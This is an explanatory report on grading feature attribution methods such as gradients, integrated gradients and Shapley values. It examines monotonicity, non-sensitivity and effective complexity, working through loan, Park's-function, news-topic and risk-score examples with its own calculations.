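# Monotonicity, continuity and feature mutual information as measures of feature attribution quality

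## What an attribution map claims, and why it is hard to grade

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table, a number for how much that input mattered to the prediction. Developers use these explanations to find out what a trained model relies on, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Monotonicity, continuity and feature mutual information measure the quality of these explanations by calculation, without asking people to judge them.

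Suppose a lender's model takes two figures about an applicant, the loan size her income supports and the loan size her collateral supports, and returns the smaller. In units of $100,000, her income supports 1 and her collateral 3, so the model returns 1. An attribution for this prediction is a pair of numbers, one for each input. It might be (1, 0), which gives income all the credit, or (½, ½), which splits the credit equally.

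For an image, the list has an entry for every pixel, which is too many to read, so people draw it as a heatmap. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows a picture that a neural network classifies as "boat" next to a heatmap of it, with the most relevant pixels in red. The heatmap amounts to a claim about how much each pixel contributed to the output "boat". Much of the trouble with attribution arises because "contributed" can mean several things.

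### Four methods and the baseline

The model's output (the score for "boat", or the size of the loan) is f, the input is x, its i-th feature is xᵢ, and the number of features is d.

The cheapest method is the gradient, also called saliency. It scores a feature by the slope of the output at x:

|∂f/∂xᵢ|

Some gradient maps keep the sign of the gradient and others square it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such maps for image classifiers and used them as a starting point for separating the object from its background. In the loan example, a little more income raises the loan one for one and a little more collateral does nothing, so the gradient is (1, 0). But the gradient describes what a tiny change would do, not what produced the output. Montavon and colleagues point out that a car detector's gradient shows what would make the picture more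 or less like a car, but not what makes it a car.

A feature can contribute a lot to the output even where the gradient is small. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, entirely because of that feature. But the curve has flattened by x = 1, which researchers call saturation, and the gradient there is about 0.034.

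Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, input times gradient equals the term that the feature adds to the sum. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores also add up to the output in networks of rectified linear units (units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero), provided the network has no constant "bias" terms. In other models the scores need not add up to the output, and in the saturated example the score is again 0.034. Input times gradient also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, whatever the slope. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, a set of test cases for attribution methods, give the example of a medical model that reads a heart rate of 0, which scores zero although hardly any value could matter more.

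The remaining two methods need a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for "feature absent", because assigning credit or blame to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The usual baseline is a black picture for images, a vector of zeros for text, and zeros or the average row for tables.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

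(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so in the saturated example they total the full 0.993. In the loan example, with a baseline of (0, 0), income is the smaller figure everywhere on the line after the start, so the scores are (1, 0).

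Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. The score of feature i is then

Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The formula looks worse than it is. Switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, note how far the output moves when feature i has its turn, and average over all possible orders. In the loan example, if income goes first the output stays at 0, because there is no collateral yet, and collateral then lifts it to 1. In the opposite order income gets the whole 1. The average is (½, ½). These scores satisfy completeness too, but the exact sum takes 2^d evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally out of reach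 above 20 features. Programs such as KernelSHAP estimate it from a sample.

| Method | Loan: income, collateral | Saturated model, one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0.034 |
| Input times gradient | 1, 0 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1, 0 | 0.993 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | ½, ½ | 0.993 |

Attributions can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If the loan model and the applicant stay the same but the baseline becomes someone with the same income and no collateral, (1, 0), integrated gradients yields (0, 1), and all the credit moves from income to collateral. Neither result is wrong, since the first compares the applicant with a person who has nothing and the second with a person who lacks only collateral. With a black baseline for images, a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the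 model recognises the object by its dark parts.

### No answer key

Ideally, we would grade an attribution against the correct one, but for most models nobody knows what the correct one is. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on 362 publications about evaluating explanations, explains that finding it would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what people wanted the explanation for. One way around this is to build the model by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' test networks, certain inputs add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities, which means that any credit they receive is a mistake.

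Hand-built models catch plain mistakes, but they do not settle the loan example, where the model simply takes the smaller figure and two respectable methods still give different answers. The applicant has collateral to spare, so only her income limits the loan, which favours (1, 0). But she would have got nothing with income or collateral alone, which favours an even split. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function, and although their own method gives (1, 0), they concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

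They had turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered data. One such axiom is completeness, and another is that two features with the same role and the same values should get the same score. Shapley values satisfy both, so these two axioms do not settle which method to use. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to early claims that axioms single out integrated gradients. It supplies four new sets of axioms, each of which picks out the method from a class of attribution methods. These results support integrated gradients only for someone who already accepts the axioms.

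This matters because attribution methods often disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six methods, including the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, on the same predictions. One of its datasets, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants in seven columns, including age, number of prior crimes and length of stay in jail. A neural network predicted whether each defendant's official risk score was high or low. The paper compared the methods' rankings of the seven columns using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative on multiple defendants.

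The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and input times gradient agreed well with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is roughly what one would expect from the formulas, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures slopes weighted by the feature's size. With images, agreement depended heavily on the setting. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of only 0.001 over single pixels, while KernelSHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, reached 0.90 over whole patches of the image. These two comparisons used different methods as well as different features, so they do not show that using patches is enough to bring agreement.

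Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

A case that Montavon and colleagues retell from Lapuschkin and colleagues shows the problem with choosing an attribution method because its maps make sense. Two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, had similar accuracy on the category "horse". Heatmaps for the neural network followed the contour of the horse, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs.

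The tag map was accurate, since the classifier did rely mostly on the tag, even though the map looks like a failure of the explanation method. It was faithful but not plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A map for the same classifier that traced the horse would convince nearly everyone but be false. Real methods can come close to this. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produced much the same maps after random numbers had replaced the model's trained weights, so those maps can hardly show what the model learned.

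Usefulness, a third property, is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. If an engineer has to predict how cropping the tags out of the photographs will affect the Fisher vector classifier, the tag map leads her to the right answer, that accuracy will drop, and the horse-shaped map leads her to the wrong one. The tag map doesn't help someone decide whether a photograph contains a horse, though it is just as faithful as before. A claim that an explanation is useful therefore means little unless the task is specified.

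When a map looks odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that guessing wrong is harmful either way, since people end up distrusting a sound model or, worse, trusting a flawed one. They also cite van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who report that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. This is a good reason to grade faithfulness in a way that does not depend on anyone's impression.

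### Deletion tests and unrealistic inputs

The best-known attempt to grade an attribution map is the deletion test, called pixel-flipping when the inputs are images. The tester records the model's output, removes the feature with the highest score, records the output again, and repeats this until no features remain. To remove a feature, the tester overwrites it, using black for an image patch or zeros for a word. The recorded outputs form a curve, and the grade is the area under it. A small area is good because it means the output dropped sharply as soon as the supposedly important features were removed.

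If a model adds up three contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the largest first gives the outputs 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, while removing the smallest first gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. With the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, the areas under the two output curves are about 0.32 and 0.58, and the test correctly gives the first order the better grade. But the test uses only the order, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same grade as the true contributions. In the loan example, removing either income or collateral drops the loan from 1 to 0, so the attributions (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) all get the same grade, even though none of the four methods gives (0, 1) from a zero baseline.

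A more serious objection is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. When a dozen black squares cover parts of a photograph, the output may fall simply because the network was never trained on such pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. It also applies to tables. Setting the age column of the COMPAS data to zero, for example, gives the model a newborn defendant to assess. Even when each value is realistic, the combination may not be. If two columns always move together, keeping one and zeroing the other describes a case that never occurs. A model's output on such inputs is more or less an accident of training, so it is poor evidence about the attribution, but the test relies on it.

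Montavon and colleagues advise removing features in a way that keeps the altered image as close as possible to real data. This is sensible, but it requires some way to estimate what real data would look like in the gaps, such as a second model trained to fill them. Hooker and colleagues instead proposed "remove and retrain". They delete the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, train a new model on what is left, and compare its drop in accuracy with the drop after deleting features at random. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. However, it is a different model from the one that needed explaining, and every point on the accuracy curve requires a full round of training.

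Attribution methods can have the same problem. Shapley values are computed from the same kind of partly deleted inputs, and integrated gradients with a black baseline uses a series of darkened versions of the image. If a test also blackens pixels to grade such a method, the test and the method both treat black as missing information, which may improve the method's grade.

Monotonicity compares the attributions with the effects of individual features on the model's output. Continuity compares the maps of nearly equal inputs. Feature mutual information compares the features an explanation uses with the raw inputs they came from.

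## Monotonicity as agreement between scores and single-feature effects

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose that a feature is important to a prediction to the extent that the prediction would be imprecise without knowledge of that feature. To measure this, they keep every other feature at its actual value, vary the unknown one at random, and calculate the average distance between the model's output and the actual prediction, which they call the feature's expected error. Monotonicity is the agreement between the ranking of features by expected error and their ranking by attribution size. Arya and colleagues had already used the name in 2019 for a different test, based on changes in the predicted class's probability.

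The procedure avoids some of the problems with deletion tests. It changes only one feature at a time, so an altered photograph differs from a real one in a single pixel, whereas a deletion test might add a dozen black squares. It also tries many values for that feature instead of one baseline, so a pixel that is already black can have a large expected error even though blackening it changes nothing. The model also stays the same throughout. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object to Hooker and colleagues' "remove and retrain" because it changes the model. A retrained model may do well without a feature just because another feature carries the same information, which is a fact about the data rather than the model being explained.

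### From expected error to a score

Let x* be the input to explain, y* = f(x*) the prediction, and aᵢ the attribution of feature i. If every feature except i stays at its value in x*, the model becomes a function of one variable, fᵢ. The requirement is then

|aᵢ| ∝ E[ℓ(y*, fᵢ)] = ∫ ℓ(y*, fᵢ(xᵢ)) p(xᵢ) dxᵢ

The loss ℓ measures how far an output lies from the prediction, for example as the squared difference. The distribution p gives the values that feature i might have had, and the integral averages the loss over them. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

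In the loan example, the applicant's income supports a loan of 1 and her collateral supports a loan of 3. Suppose each figure is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4. If her income is unknown and her collateral stays at 3, the loan could be anything from 0 to 3, and the expected squared error is 1.75. If her collateral is unknown and her income stays at 1, the loan changes only when the collateral drops below 1, and the expected squared error is about 0.08. Income therefore matters far more, which fits the attribution (1, 0) and contradicts (0, 1), although the two scored the same on the deletion test.

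Strict proportionality would be too strong a requirement. In the model f = 2x₁ + x₂, if both inputs have the same range and the same actual value, x₁ has twice the slope of x₂ but four times the expected squared error. The slopes would therefore fail the requirement even though they describe the model perfectly. They would meet it under absolute error. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compute their score from only the order of the features, which is the same under either loss in this example.

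That score is Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the expected errors. Each list of numbers becomes a list of ranks, with 1 for the smallest, and tied numbers share the average of the ranks they occupy. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − r̄)²]

Here rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks of feature i in the two lists, and r̄ is the average rank. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

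The attribution (1, 0) for the loan scores 1 and (0, 1) scores −1. The score is undefined for (½, ½), the even split that Shapley values give. Its two entries tie, so both deviations from the average rank are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Having only two features makes this an extreme case, but ties also affect scores on longer lists.

### Loss, distribution and sign

Computing monotonicity requires choosing ℓ and p. For the loss ℓ, squared error is usual when the model returns a quantity, and cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, suits a classifier. Choosing p is harder because it determines what "not knowing" a feature means.

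Suppose a model uses a person's height in centimetres and ignores a second column that gives the same height in inches. If p is independent of the other columns, not knowing the centimetres causes a large error and not knowing the inches causes none. If p is conditional on the other columns, the centimetres can be calculated from the inches, so the expected error is zero for both. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow either version, depending on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". The independent version is the natural one for faithfulness, since it correctly shows that the model uses only the centimetres. But it also gives the model inputs in which the two heights disagree, a milder form of the unrealistic-input problem. The conditional version avoids such inputs but requires estimating how each feature depends on all the others.

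The score uses absolute values because an expected error has no direction, so it ignores whether a feature pushed the output up or down. For example, an explanation that counts an applicant's debts in her favour gets the same monotonicity as one that correctly counts them against her.

### A worked example

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested their measures on a function that Park had proposed in 1992 for other purposes:

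f(x) = ⅔e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

The function takes six inputs between 0 and 1, but its formula does not use x₄ or x₅, so a good attribution should give them zero. At the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), the published monotonicity is 0.99 for the gradient, 0.82 for input times gradient, 0.59 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for random attributions.

The numbers in the next two tables are a calculation made here, not figures from the paper. They assume squared error, inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a baseline of zero for integrated gradients. For x₀, with x₁ held at 0.48, the part of the function that varies is 1.077e^(x₀), so the expected error is

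1.077² × ∫₀¹ (e^u − e^0.24)² du ≈ 1.161 × 0.442 ≈ 0.513

The other features work the same way. The attributions are absolute values.

| Feature | Expected error | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.513 | 1.370 | 0.329 | 0.234 |
| x₁ | 0.181 | 1.370 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| x₂ | 0.002 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.304 |
| x₃ | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.270 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
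| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking each column from smallest to largest gives:

| Feature | Expected error | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| x₁ | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| x₃ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| x₄ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₅ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Monotonicity** | | 0.985 | 0.824 | 0.588 |

The average rank is 3.5. For input times gradient, the products of the deviations from 3.5 sum to 14 and each list's squared deviations sum to 17, so the correlation is 14/17, or 0.824. For integrated gradients, the correlation is 10/17. All three scores round to the published ones. Using absolute error instead of squared error would not change any of the ranks.

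The gradient misses a perfect score only because it gives x₀ and x₁ equal attributions. Both have the same slope at this point, but x₀ is lower in its range and has more room to raise the output. Input times gradient ranks x₀ below x₃ because x₀ has a small value and x₃ a large one. Integrated gradients ranks x₀ below both x₂ and x₃. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call this incorrect and unfaithful, because not knowing x₀ would leave the output much more uncertain than not knowing x₂.

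That verdict depends on the paper's definition of importance. With x₃ held at 0.99, the terms x₂ and −x₃ sin(x₂) nearly cancel, and changing x₂ has almost no effect on the output. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs up from zero together, so x₃ is still small for much of the way and x₂ adds to the output with little to cancel it. The method therefore assigns +0.304 to x₂ and −0.270 to x₃, which sum to 0.034, the amount those terms contribute to f. These attributions correctly describe how the output rose from its value at zero, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if x₂ alone changed, which is what monotonicity tests. The experiment shows that the score follows the paper's definition of importance, but it cannot show that the definition is right.

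The two unused inputs also inflate the correlations. Every method except the random one gives x₄ and x₅ zero, which is easy for methods that use slopes. On the other four features alone, the correlation would be 0.95 for the gradient, 0.40 for input times gradient and −0.40 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the four active features in closer to reverse order, and the two zeros raise its correlation to 0.59. A list that gives each active feature a 1 and the other two a 0 would have a correlation of 0.84, higher than two of the three real methods, although it contains no information about which active feature matters most.

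### Choosing the distribution can choose the winner

Changing p can change which method scores highest, even if the function and the attributions stay the same. If the unknown feature varies only slightly around its actual value, and by the same amount for every feature, the expected squared error is roughly the squared slope times a constant. Ranking by expected error is then the same as ranking by gradient, so the gradient scores 1 by construction. If the noise is proportional to each feature's value, the expected error follows the square of the product of slope and value, so input times gradient scores 1 by construction. In the extreme case, p always sets the unknown feature to zero. These scores for Park's function are again this report's own calculations.

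| Replacement for the unknown feature | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Slight noise, equal for all features | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Slight noise, proportional to the value | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Always zero | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients comes last in every row, but whether the gradient or input times gradient ranks higher depends on the distribution. The measure needs no baseline, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count as an advantage over some other measures. However, the distribution plays much the same role as a baseline, and a monotonicity score means little unless it is reported with the distribution.

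Something similar happens on real data. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, present an attribution method that divides the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each. They measured its monotonicity twice, using squared error and uniform inputs, letting a feature vary once within the box around the input and once over its whole range. On house sales data, with a model made of many small decision trees, the Shapley-based method SHAP did best within the box, averaging 0.52 against 0.37 for GLEAMS. Over the whole range, GLEAMS did best, averaging 0.47 against 0.37 for SHAP.

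In Visani and colleagues' comparison, partial dependence, which tracks how the output responds to one feature in isolation, generally had the highest monotonicity. On wine data it averaged 0.70 and 0.89 over the whole range for the two models tested, while SHAP averaged 0.27 and 0.78. Another check used models trained on only six of the wine features, which should therefore have received the six highest scores. On average, SHAP found all six for one model and 87% of them for the other, while partial dependence found half. Visani and colleagues attribute partial dependence's good monotonicity to its design, since it measures a feature's impact on the predictions, which is close to what the monotonicity score measures. The wine results suggest that a method can do well on monotonicity because its formula resembles the expected error, and still fail to find the features that a model uses. This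 is only suggestive, though, because the two checks used different models.

The measure also varies in software. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, a guide to a library for grading explanations, lists it under faithfulness. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes the library's version as a correlation between attributions and the variance of the prediction under perturbation, and *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also correlates attributions with output variances. Variance in the textbook sense is the spread of the outputs around their own average, whereas expected squared error is their spread around the actual prediction. The two can rank features in opposite orders. For example, let the model be the weighted sum f = x₁ + 1.5x₂ at the point (1, 0.5), with both inputs uniform from 0 to 1. The expected squared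 errors are 0.33 and 0.19, because x₁ is at the top of its range and can only fall, but the variances are 0.08 and 0.19. The gradient (1, 1.5) therefore scores −1 with errors and 1 with variances.

*DocXEval* also adds up attributions over groups of features before comparing them with the outputs. Grouping makes the effects larger and reduces computation, but it tests groups rather than single features, and the result can depend on how the features are grouped. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces an attribution method based on variance, computed monotonicity one feature at a time with 10 samples. If outputs follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from ten of them has a standard error of almost half the true variance. With so few samples, features with clearly different effects will usually still be ranked correctly, but those with similar effects can easily be ranked in the wrong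 order by chance.

### Non-sensitivity and effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez meant people to use monotonicity together with other measures to choose which explanations are worth testing with human participants. Two of the others cover cases that a rank correlation handles badly.

Non-sensitivity checks the zeros. Let A₀ be the set of features with zero attribution and X₀ the set with zero expected error. Non-sensitivity is the number of features that belong to one set but not the other:

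|A₀ △ X₀|

Despite the name, a low value is good, because the measure counts features that the explanation gets wrong, either by crediting a feature that has no effect or by giving zero to one that does. On Park's function, the gradient-based methods score 0 and the random attributions score 2, one for each unused input. Dembinsky and colleagues class this measure with comparisons against known important features. That description fits when the model is a simple formula, since the formula shows which features matter. On a trained network, features with no effect have to be identified by sampling, and a method that estimates its attributions from samples will rarely produce an exact zero.

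The loan example shows that monotonicity and non-sensitivity can favour different explanations. Collateral has a small but positive expected error, since the loan would fall if the collateral dropped below 1. The attribution (1, 0) gives collateral zero, so it has a perfect monotonicity of 1 but one non-sensitivity mistake. The even split (½, ½) has no non-sensitivity mistakes, but it has no monotonicity score.

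Effective complexity evaluates a group of features together, rather than one at a time as the previous two measures do. The tester holds the k features with the largest absolute attributions at their actual values, lets all the others vary together, and computes the expected error. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which this error is below a chosen tolerance ε. If it is 3, fixing the three top-ranked features is enough to keep the expected error below ε while the rest vary. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez take a low value as a sign that the explanation is simple, because it needs few features, and broad, because it holds for every input that shares those features' values.

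On Park's function they report 3 for the gradient and input times gradient, 4 for integrated gradients and 6 for the random attributions. The expected errors above show why. The top three features for the gradient are x₀, x₁ and x₃, and holding them fixed leaves only x₂ to vary, which gives an error of 0.002. The top three for integrated gradients are x₁, x₂ and x₃, which leaves x₀ to vary and gives an error of 0.513. We calculated that any tolerance between 0.003 and 0.1, including VARSHAP's setting of 0.05, gives the published values for these methods. With a tolerance of 0.2, the gradient's value would fall to 2, because x₂ and x₃ could then both vary without the error exceeding the tolerance.

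### The news excerpt

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also tried their measures on a neural network that sorts news by topic with 89% accuracy on test data. They chose an excerpt about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea, and all three attribution methods gave a non-zero score to each of its 25 words and punctuation marks.

| Method | Monotonicity | Effective complexity | Share of altered texts that kept their topic |
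|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 17 | 0.77 |
| Input times gradient | 0.35 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 6 | 0.76 |

The last column comes from a separate check. For each method, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept the number of top-ranked words given by its effective complexity, replaced the rest with random words from the news collection, and had the network classify the text by topic again. With integrated gradients, they replaced 19 of the 25 words and the network still gave the original topic 76% of the time. With the gradient, they replaced only 8 words and the figure was 77%. In the altered texts they print, the words kept for integrated gradients include "coup", "equatorial" and "guinea". The 17 words kept for the gradient include none of these, but do include words such as "of" and "a".

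Their interpretation is that integrated gradients identified the most important group of words but scored the individual words within it inaccurately. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for this text, since the topic survived heavy rewriting. But this evidence is not fully independent of effective complexity, because both checks keep the same words and vary the rest. The evidence for the second claim is a monotonicity of 0.20, which a meaningless ranking could easily produce. Two unrelated rankings of 25 items have a correlation of zero on average, but individual correlations typically differ from zero by about 0.2, and even 0.35 could occur by chance. The differences between the three methods are no better supported.

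They also come from a single excerpt. In Visani and colleagues' experiments, scores varied widely around their averages. For one wine model, SHAP's average monotonicity within the box was 0.40, with a reported interval from −0.08 to 0.76. Another news item could well have ranked the three methods differently, so the experiment is best taken as a demonstration of how to use the measures.

### When either of two features is enough

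Words in a news item are often redundant. "Coup" and "mercenaries" might each be enough to mark an item as world news, so removing only one of them would change nothing. Monotonicity is a very poor measure in such cases, as a made-up example shows.

A lender's risk score adds 4 points if a customer has missed a mortgage payment or a card payment, or both, and 1 point if she has recently moved house:

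f = 4(x₁ OR x₂) + x₃

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A customer with all three has a score of 5. Suppose each unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If only the mortgage payment is unknown, the score is still 5, because the missed card payment adds the 4 points either way. The same is true if only the card payment is unknown. If only the move is unknown, the score is 4 half of the time and 5 otherwise. The expected squared errors are therefore (0, 0, 0.5).

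With a zero baseline, the Shapley calculation gives 4 points to whichever missed payment is added first and always gives 1 point to the move. Averaged over all orders, each missed payment gets 2 points. The resulting attribution, (2, 2, 1), accounts for all 5 points and gives the missed payments higher scores than the move. Its ranks are (2.5, 2.5, 1), while those of the expected errors are (1.5, 1.5, 3), so its monotonicity is −1, the worst possible. The attribution (0, 0, 1), which leaves out the missed payments, has a monotonicity of 1.

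That result can be defended if the customer wants to know which single fact, had it been different, would have changed her score, since only the move would have. But most people who ask why a score is 5 would think it absurd to mention the house move and not the missed payments. Non-sensitivity does not help either, because both payments have an expected error of zero and their Shapley values therefore count as two mistakes. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe X₀ in words as the features on which the model does not functionally depend, but the model does depend on the payments. Their formula does not match this description because it measures only the effect of changing one feature while the others keep their actual values.

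Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge that monotonicity and non-sensitivity account only for individual features, and they offer effective complexity to cover interactions between features. In this example, it helps at some tolerances and not at others. With a tolerance of 1, the Shapley values have an effective complexity of 1, because holding one missed payment fixed leaves only the move uncertain, with an error of 0.5. For (0, 0, 1), holding the move fixed leaves both payments unknown, and one time in four the score loses all 4 points, for an expected squared error of 4. That attribution needs a second feature, so its effective complexity is 2 and the Shapley values correctly rank higher.

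With a tolerance of 0.1, the order reverses. The Shapley values now need all three features because they rank both payments ahead of the move, even though the second payment adds nothing once the first is known. The attribution (0, 0, 1) still needs two, the move and either payment. Effective complexity can therefore correct the problem, but only when the tolerance is loose enough to ignore the move, and nobody could tell whether it is without already understanding the model.

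A more direct remedy is to change several features at once. Sensitivity-n, a test from Ancona and colleagues, alters subsets of a fixed size n and compares the change in output with the sum of the attributions in each subset. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes it in an online catalogue of tests. When two features are set to zero, the customer's score falls by 4 if both are missed payments and by 1 if one is the move. The Shapley values for these pairs sum to 4, 3 and 3, which correlates perfectly with the changes. For (0, 0, 1) the sums are 0, 1 and 1, and the correlation is −1. Testing pairs therefore reverses the result from monotonicity. But pairs would fail too if any one of three missed payments could add the 4 points, and the test would then need triples. The 25 words of the news excerpt form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples.

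## Other measures that go by the name monotonicity

An older measure called monotonicity also tests how features act together, by adding them one after another. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes it as one of two metrics in AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), IBM's open-source toolkit for explaining models. The test starts with every feature at its baseline. It then restores the features to their actual values one at a time, from least to most important, and records the probability of the predicted class after each addition. The explanation passes if the probability never falls. The reasoning is that each addition supplies more evidence for the class, so the model should become more confident.

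Arya and colleagues credit the idea to a paper by Luss and colleagues, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019), and the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) repeats the credit. The 2019 paper's abstract describes a method for explaining image classifications, partly by showing what additions to an image would change its class. The abstract does not mention a test for attributions, so the toolkit paper is the better source for the rule.

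Even there, the rule has two versions, and some correct explanations pass only one of them. Arya and colleagues write that the test adds the features "that have positive relevance", which leaves out any feature with a negative score. On the *Metrics* page of AIX360's documentation, the test adds every feature. The toolkit's tutorial also passes in LIME's signed weights without removing the negative ones.

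### Every order passes, or every order fails

Suppose a classifier adds up one contribution from each of three features and turns the sum z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the baseline the sum is 0, so the probability is 0.5.

If the contributions are (3, 2, 1), the exact attribution gives the order 1, 2, 3. The sums are 1, 3 and 6, and the probabilities are 0.731, 0.953 and 0.998, so the explanation passes. The reverse order gives 0.953, 0.993 and 0.998, which also passes. Because every contribution is positive, the probability rises in any order, so a random attribution always passes.

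If the contributions are (3, −1, −2), sorting the exact attribution by signed value puts −2 first, then −1, then 3. The probabilities are 0.119, 0.047 and 0.500, so the exact attribution fails. Sorting by absolute size does not help, because the probabilities are then 0.269, 0.047 and 0.500. In fact all six orders fail, since a negative contribution lowers the probability whenever it arrives. (A final probability of 0.5 is a tie between the classes, but a small positive constant in the sum would break it without changing the pattern.)

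The explanation does not affect the result in either case. For a model of this kind, the test that adds every feature only checks whether the model has any negative contributions, which depends only on the model and the input.

The rank correlation between absolute attributions and expected errors does better here. If all three inputs have the same actual value and distribution, the exact attribution scores 1 in both cases, and an attribution that reverses the order of (3, 2, 1) scores −1.

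The exact attribution of (3, −1, −2) also passes if the test adds only the features with positive scores, as Arya and colleagues specify. The test then adds just the feature scored 3, and the probability rises to 0.953. An attribution with all the signs flipped, (−3, 1, 2), would fail because the test would add the two harmful features. The test is then a check on signs, and it is easy to pass. The attribution (0.1, −50, −50) passes too, although the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

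When features interact, the order can matter, but the test may favour the wrong order. Suppose a sentiment classifier's sum is 2 for a review containing only "good", −1 for one containing only "very", and 3 for "very good". The Shapley values of the sum are 3 for "good" and 0 for "very". If the test adds every word, it adds "very" first, and the probability of a positive review falls from 0.50 to 0.27 before rising to 0.95. An explanation that ranks "very" above "good" gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.95, so it passes. This happens because the test adds the weakest features first, before the features that give them their meaning.

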